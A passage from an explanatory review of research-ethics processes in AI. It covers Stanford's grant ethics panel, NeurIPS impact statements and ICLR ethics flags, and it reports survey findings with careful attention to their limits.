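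In its first year the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a reply from all six large projects and ten of the small ones. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several.

One of the small grants was for a way of sensing stress at work. In their statement, the researchers recognised that repressive governments and oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance, but they promised only to take privacy and users' control seriously. The panel asked which features of the design would reduce the risk. After meeting one of the panel's chairs, the researchers explained how they would protect their data, but not how they would deal with what might happen once someone sold the technology. They then promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted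 this. The promise would not bind an employer who bought a stress sensor, but it went further than the original statement, and the panel obtained it before releasing any money.

### What the Stanford researchers said

Bernstein and colleagues sent a survey to the lead researchers on the 35 small grants, and researchers from 23 projects (66%) answered. The published percentages are consistent with 26 respondents, so some projects probably had more than one.

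Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. But 37% of those whom the panel had not asked to revise (apparently seven people out of 19) would do it again only if they had to. Everyone who had been asked to revise would do it again voluntarily. This is a little surprising, since they had done the most work. Perhaps they got more out of the review, but there were only about seven of them.

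Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggest the review often had only a slight influence. Four could name a concrete change they had made. One of them was considering making privacy the main subject of a project that had been about well-being in buildings. Six others had barely started their work but expected the review to shape it, and five saw no effect on their design. The last said the panel's comments might have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected.

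Researchers most often asked for more guidance. Some found the instructions vague, and others complained that the panel listed concerns without saying how serious they were. One who went through several rounds said the last one felt "a little bit like busy work" and could not see how the process differed from an ethics committee's.

No survey respondent moderately or strongly disagreed that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal. That power is stronger than anything in the prepublication review that most of Zhang and colleagues' respondents supported. In the interviews, 11 people agreed to some extent that the panel should have it, but five of them wanted the panel to try hard to improve a project first. Engineers were more hesitant, and one feared that funders would end up adding a score for social benefit to the score for scientific merit.

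These results come from very few people. If 15 of 26 respondents reported an influence on their design, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 77%. Even the unanimous result is compatible with about one in eight similar researchers refusing to take part again.

Another limitation is that the designers of the review ran the study. As a precaution, people from outside the review and the funding programme conducted the interviews, and a co-author who supervised some of the participants as a dean did not analyse the data. But respondents may still have wanted to please colleagues who could one day review their next proposal. The panel had also approved every project, so nobody in the survey had lost a grant because of the review, and a few had applied because they liked the idea of it. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand, so they can't tell whether the process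 made anyone more interested in ethics.

The 37% figure is probably the most trustworthy, because respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate their reluctance. It suggests that a voluntary review would have missed about a quarter of respondents, and presumably a larger share of nonrespondents.

Stanford has kept the requirement. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reported in a submission to the US National Science Foundation that the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. It argued that a voluntary process attracts only people who are already motivated. In response to the requests for guidance, the panel had also given applicants examples of risks and remedies. One team used these examples to work out that its tool for predicting the toxicity of new chemicals could help someone design poisons. The researchers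 consulted policymakers and companies, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel for more help. This example is encouraging, but it is a single case chosen by the people who run the process.

### The impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS began to require every submitted paper to include an impact statement, a passage on the work's possible effects on society. It received more than 9,000 submissions that year. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

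For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) ran an online survey about the new rule, which they shared through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. Of the 50 people who responded, 37 had submitted a paper. Most submitters wrote the statement without help from anyone but their co-authors, and the vast majority spent less than two hours on it. More than 75% believed that the statements were not taken into account at all, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would assess them.

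Some of the comments were scathing. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Theorists complained that their work was so far from any application that they could only speculate. Others valued the exercise because it made them think about consequences.

Of all 50 respondents, 56% disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement. Some of them may still have supported having one, since Abuhamad and Rheault found a general feeling that assessing impact is important, along with uncertainty about who should do it and how. The majority was only 28 people against 22, and the opt-in sample may have attracted people with a grievance.

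Some authors still seem to treat ethics statements as a formality. In *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people, mostly members of AI development teams, and put some questions about research ethics to about 22 AI researchers. Just over half of these researchers used feedback from ethics committees to check that they were keeping to their ethics statements. When writing the statements, 60% had trouble addressing every ethical principle and 50% said they lacked clear guidelines. One admitted to lying by repeating the same two sentences about the work posing no risk. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review, found that many authors write no ethics statement and that those who do often fail to engage with the implications of their work.

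### Why did Stanford's review get a better reception?

Nobody has compared the two schemes directly, and the samples differ so much that any explanation is an inference. Stanford's respondents had just won grants, which may have put them in a better mood than people who had rushed to meet a conference deadline.

Effort probably doesn't explain the difference. One Stanford engineer said the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology, about as long as many NeurIPS authors spent. But the engineer's team knew that a panel would read the result and did not want to be embarrassed, while most NeurIPS authors thought nobody would pay attention to what they wrote. The Stanford researchers also got feedback from the panel, which raised new issues for 26 of the 35 small projects.

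Timing probably mattered too, because Stanford's applicants could still change their plans, apart from the one who had already collected the data, whereas NeurIPS authors were describing finished work. Stanford's panel could also delay a grant or recommend against it if the statement was weak.

Penalties may achieve less without useful feedback. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, made ethics sections mandatory in 2025. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the rule caught many authors off guard, and that over 20% of submissions were rejected in the first round, mainly because they lacked the section. They interviewed 20 members of the security research community, and several warned that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, with authors getting a language model to write the section.

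### Do researchers who worry about misuse act on it?

Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, surveyed people who work on natural language processing about dual use. They advertised the survey on Twitter, Reddit and mailing lists between April and June 2022. Of the 256 people who started it, 48 finished.

Of the 48, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When they described what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8% said they took no steps. The most common precaution, mentioned by 22.7%, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Others wrote about the risks in their papers or limited access to their data and models.

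Doing nothing is not always negligent, since some language research has no obvious harmful use and a researcher may have little control over a method after publishing it. Nor can lack of interest in the subject easily explain the result. Kaffee and colleagues point out that people interested in misuse were more likely to finish the survey, so inaction may be more common in the field as a whole. (They did hear from at least one opponent, who wrote "Please don't ruin science.")

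Only 37.5% of respondents felt positive about the support their institution gave them in preventing misuse. Some of the others may have been neutral rather than dissatisfied, since they answered on a scale. Most said they had an ethics board available, but such boards rarely deal with harm from misuse.

### What do authors change after an ethics flag?

Surveys can't show whether review changes what researchers do. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the papers themselves. They studied ICLR, a large AI conference that publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. They found ethics flags on 2,498 of 47,893 submissions, and 1,857 of the flagged papers had been rejected or withdrawn. They then searched for later versions of these papers and compared 446 with the originals.

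| What changed in response to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In 370 papers (83%), the authors left the flagged methods and procedures unchanged. The other 76 included papers whose authors had removed identifying information, added safety tests or obtained review by an ethics committee.

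Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. This fits the idea that consequences affect how authors respond, because a rejected author no longer needs to satisfy the same reviewers, and reviewers at the next conference may not know about the flag.

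The reasons behind the decisions are less clear. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to an interview, but only three accepted. One thought peer review was "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared it to a coin flip. The third accepted some of the criticism as fair but saw review as an editorial process. Three people cannot represent everyone who wrote the 446 papers, and these three seem unimpressed by peer review in general, so they might have ignored technical criticism as well.

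The 83% may also make ethics flags look less effective than they are. Nishi and colleagues could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and they found no later version of 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. If authors abandoned a tenth of those, 141 papers, for ethical reasons, flags would have made a difference to as many as 217 of 587 projects, or 37%. The number abandoned because of a flag could be much smaller, since authors drop papers for many reasons and the search will have missed some later versions. The study also leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have had to make changes first.

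Some flags may not have deserved a response. In most of the 25 histories, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and several authors argued that it came from a misunderstanding or a different convention in their field. But some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

The 17% is not far below the proportion of Stanford interviewees who could name a concrete change (four out of 16). But the Stanford projects had only just begun, and several of those researchers expected to make changes later. ICLR authors had mostly finished their experiments, and following a reviewer's advice could have meant collecting the data again. For this reason, Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics check before authors submit the full paper.

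### What do the reviewers think?

People who carry out ethics reviews also have doubts about the timing. Lukaševičienė, Aliukonis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 187 European specialists between February and April 2024 for *Ethical Challenges of New Technologies and Insights from Research Ethics Experts*. More than half sat on ethics committees, and two-thirds had assessed research on AI in health. Respondents received the survey through professional networks and a shared link, and many skipped questions.

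Over 70% of respondents said the main form of oversight for AI in health was a single approval before the research starts. Only 41% considered the current system sufficient for this research, and 25% considered it insufficient, but 69% were satisfied with the oversight of biobanks, which store human tissue and data for research. These figures are based on about 75 answers.

Respondents most often selected a lack of scientific or technical understanding as an obstacle to reviewing AI in health (59%), followed by a lack of specific guidelines (46%). Reviewers were more comfortable with familiar subjects such as consent, which 72% felt competent to assess in AI research, while 21% felt incompetent to assess bias. These answers give some support to researchers who doubt that committees understand AI.

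A larger group, about 122 people, answered a question about continuous oversight, which would run from a project's design to its end. For AI in health, 73% thought this feasible. It would address risks that appear only after a committee has approved a project. But the experts were judging whether it could be done, and few had much experience of it. Only about 20% said that monitoring after approval was the usual model for AI in health. Lukaševičienė and colleagues warn that continuous oversight would mean more paperwork for researchers and more work for committees. The Stanford researchers liked a process that took a page of writing and, for most of them, a single round of comments. Nearly all of those interviewed said they would not have time for a more burdensome one.
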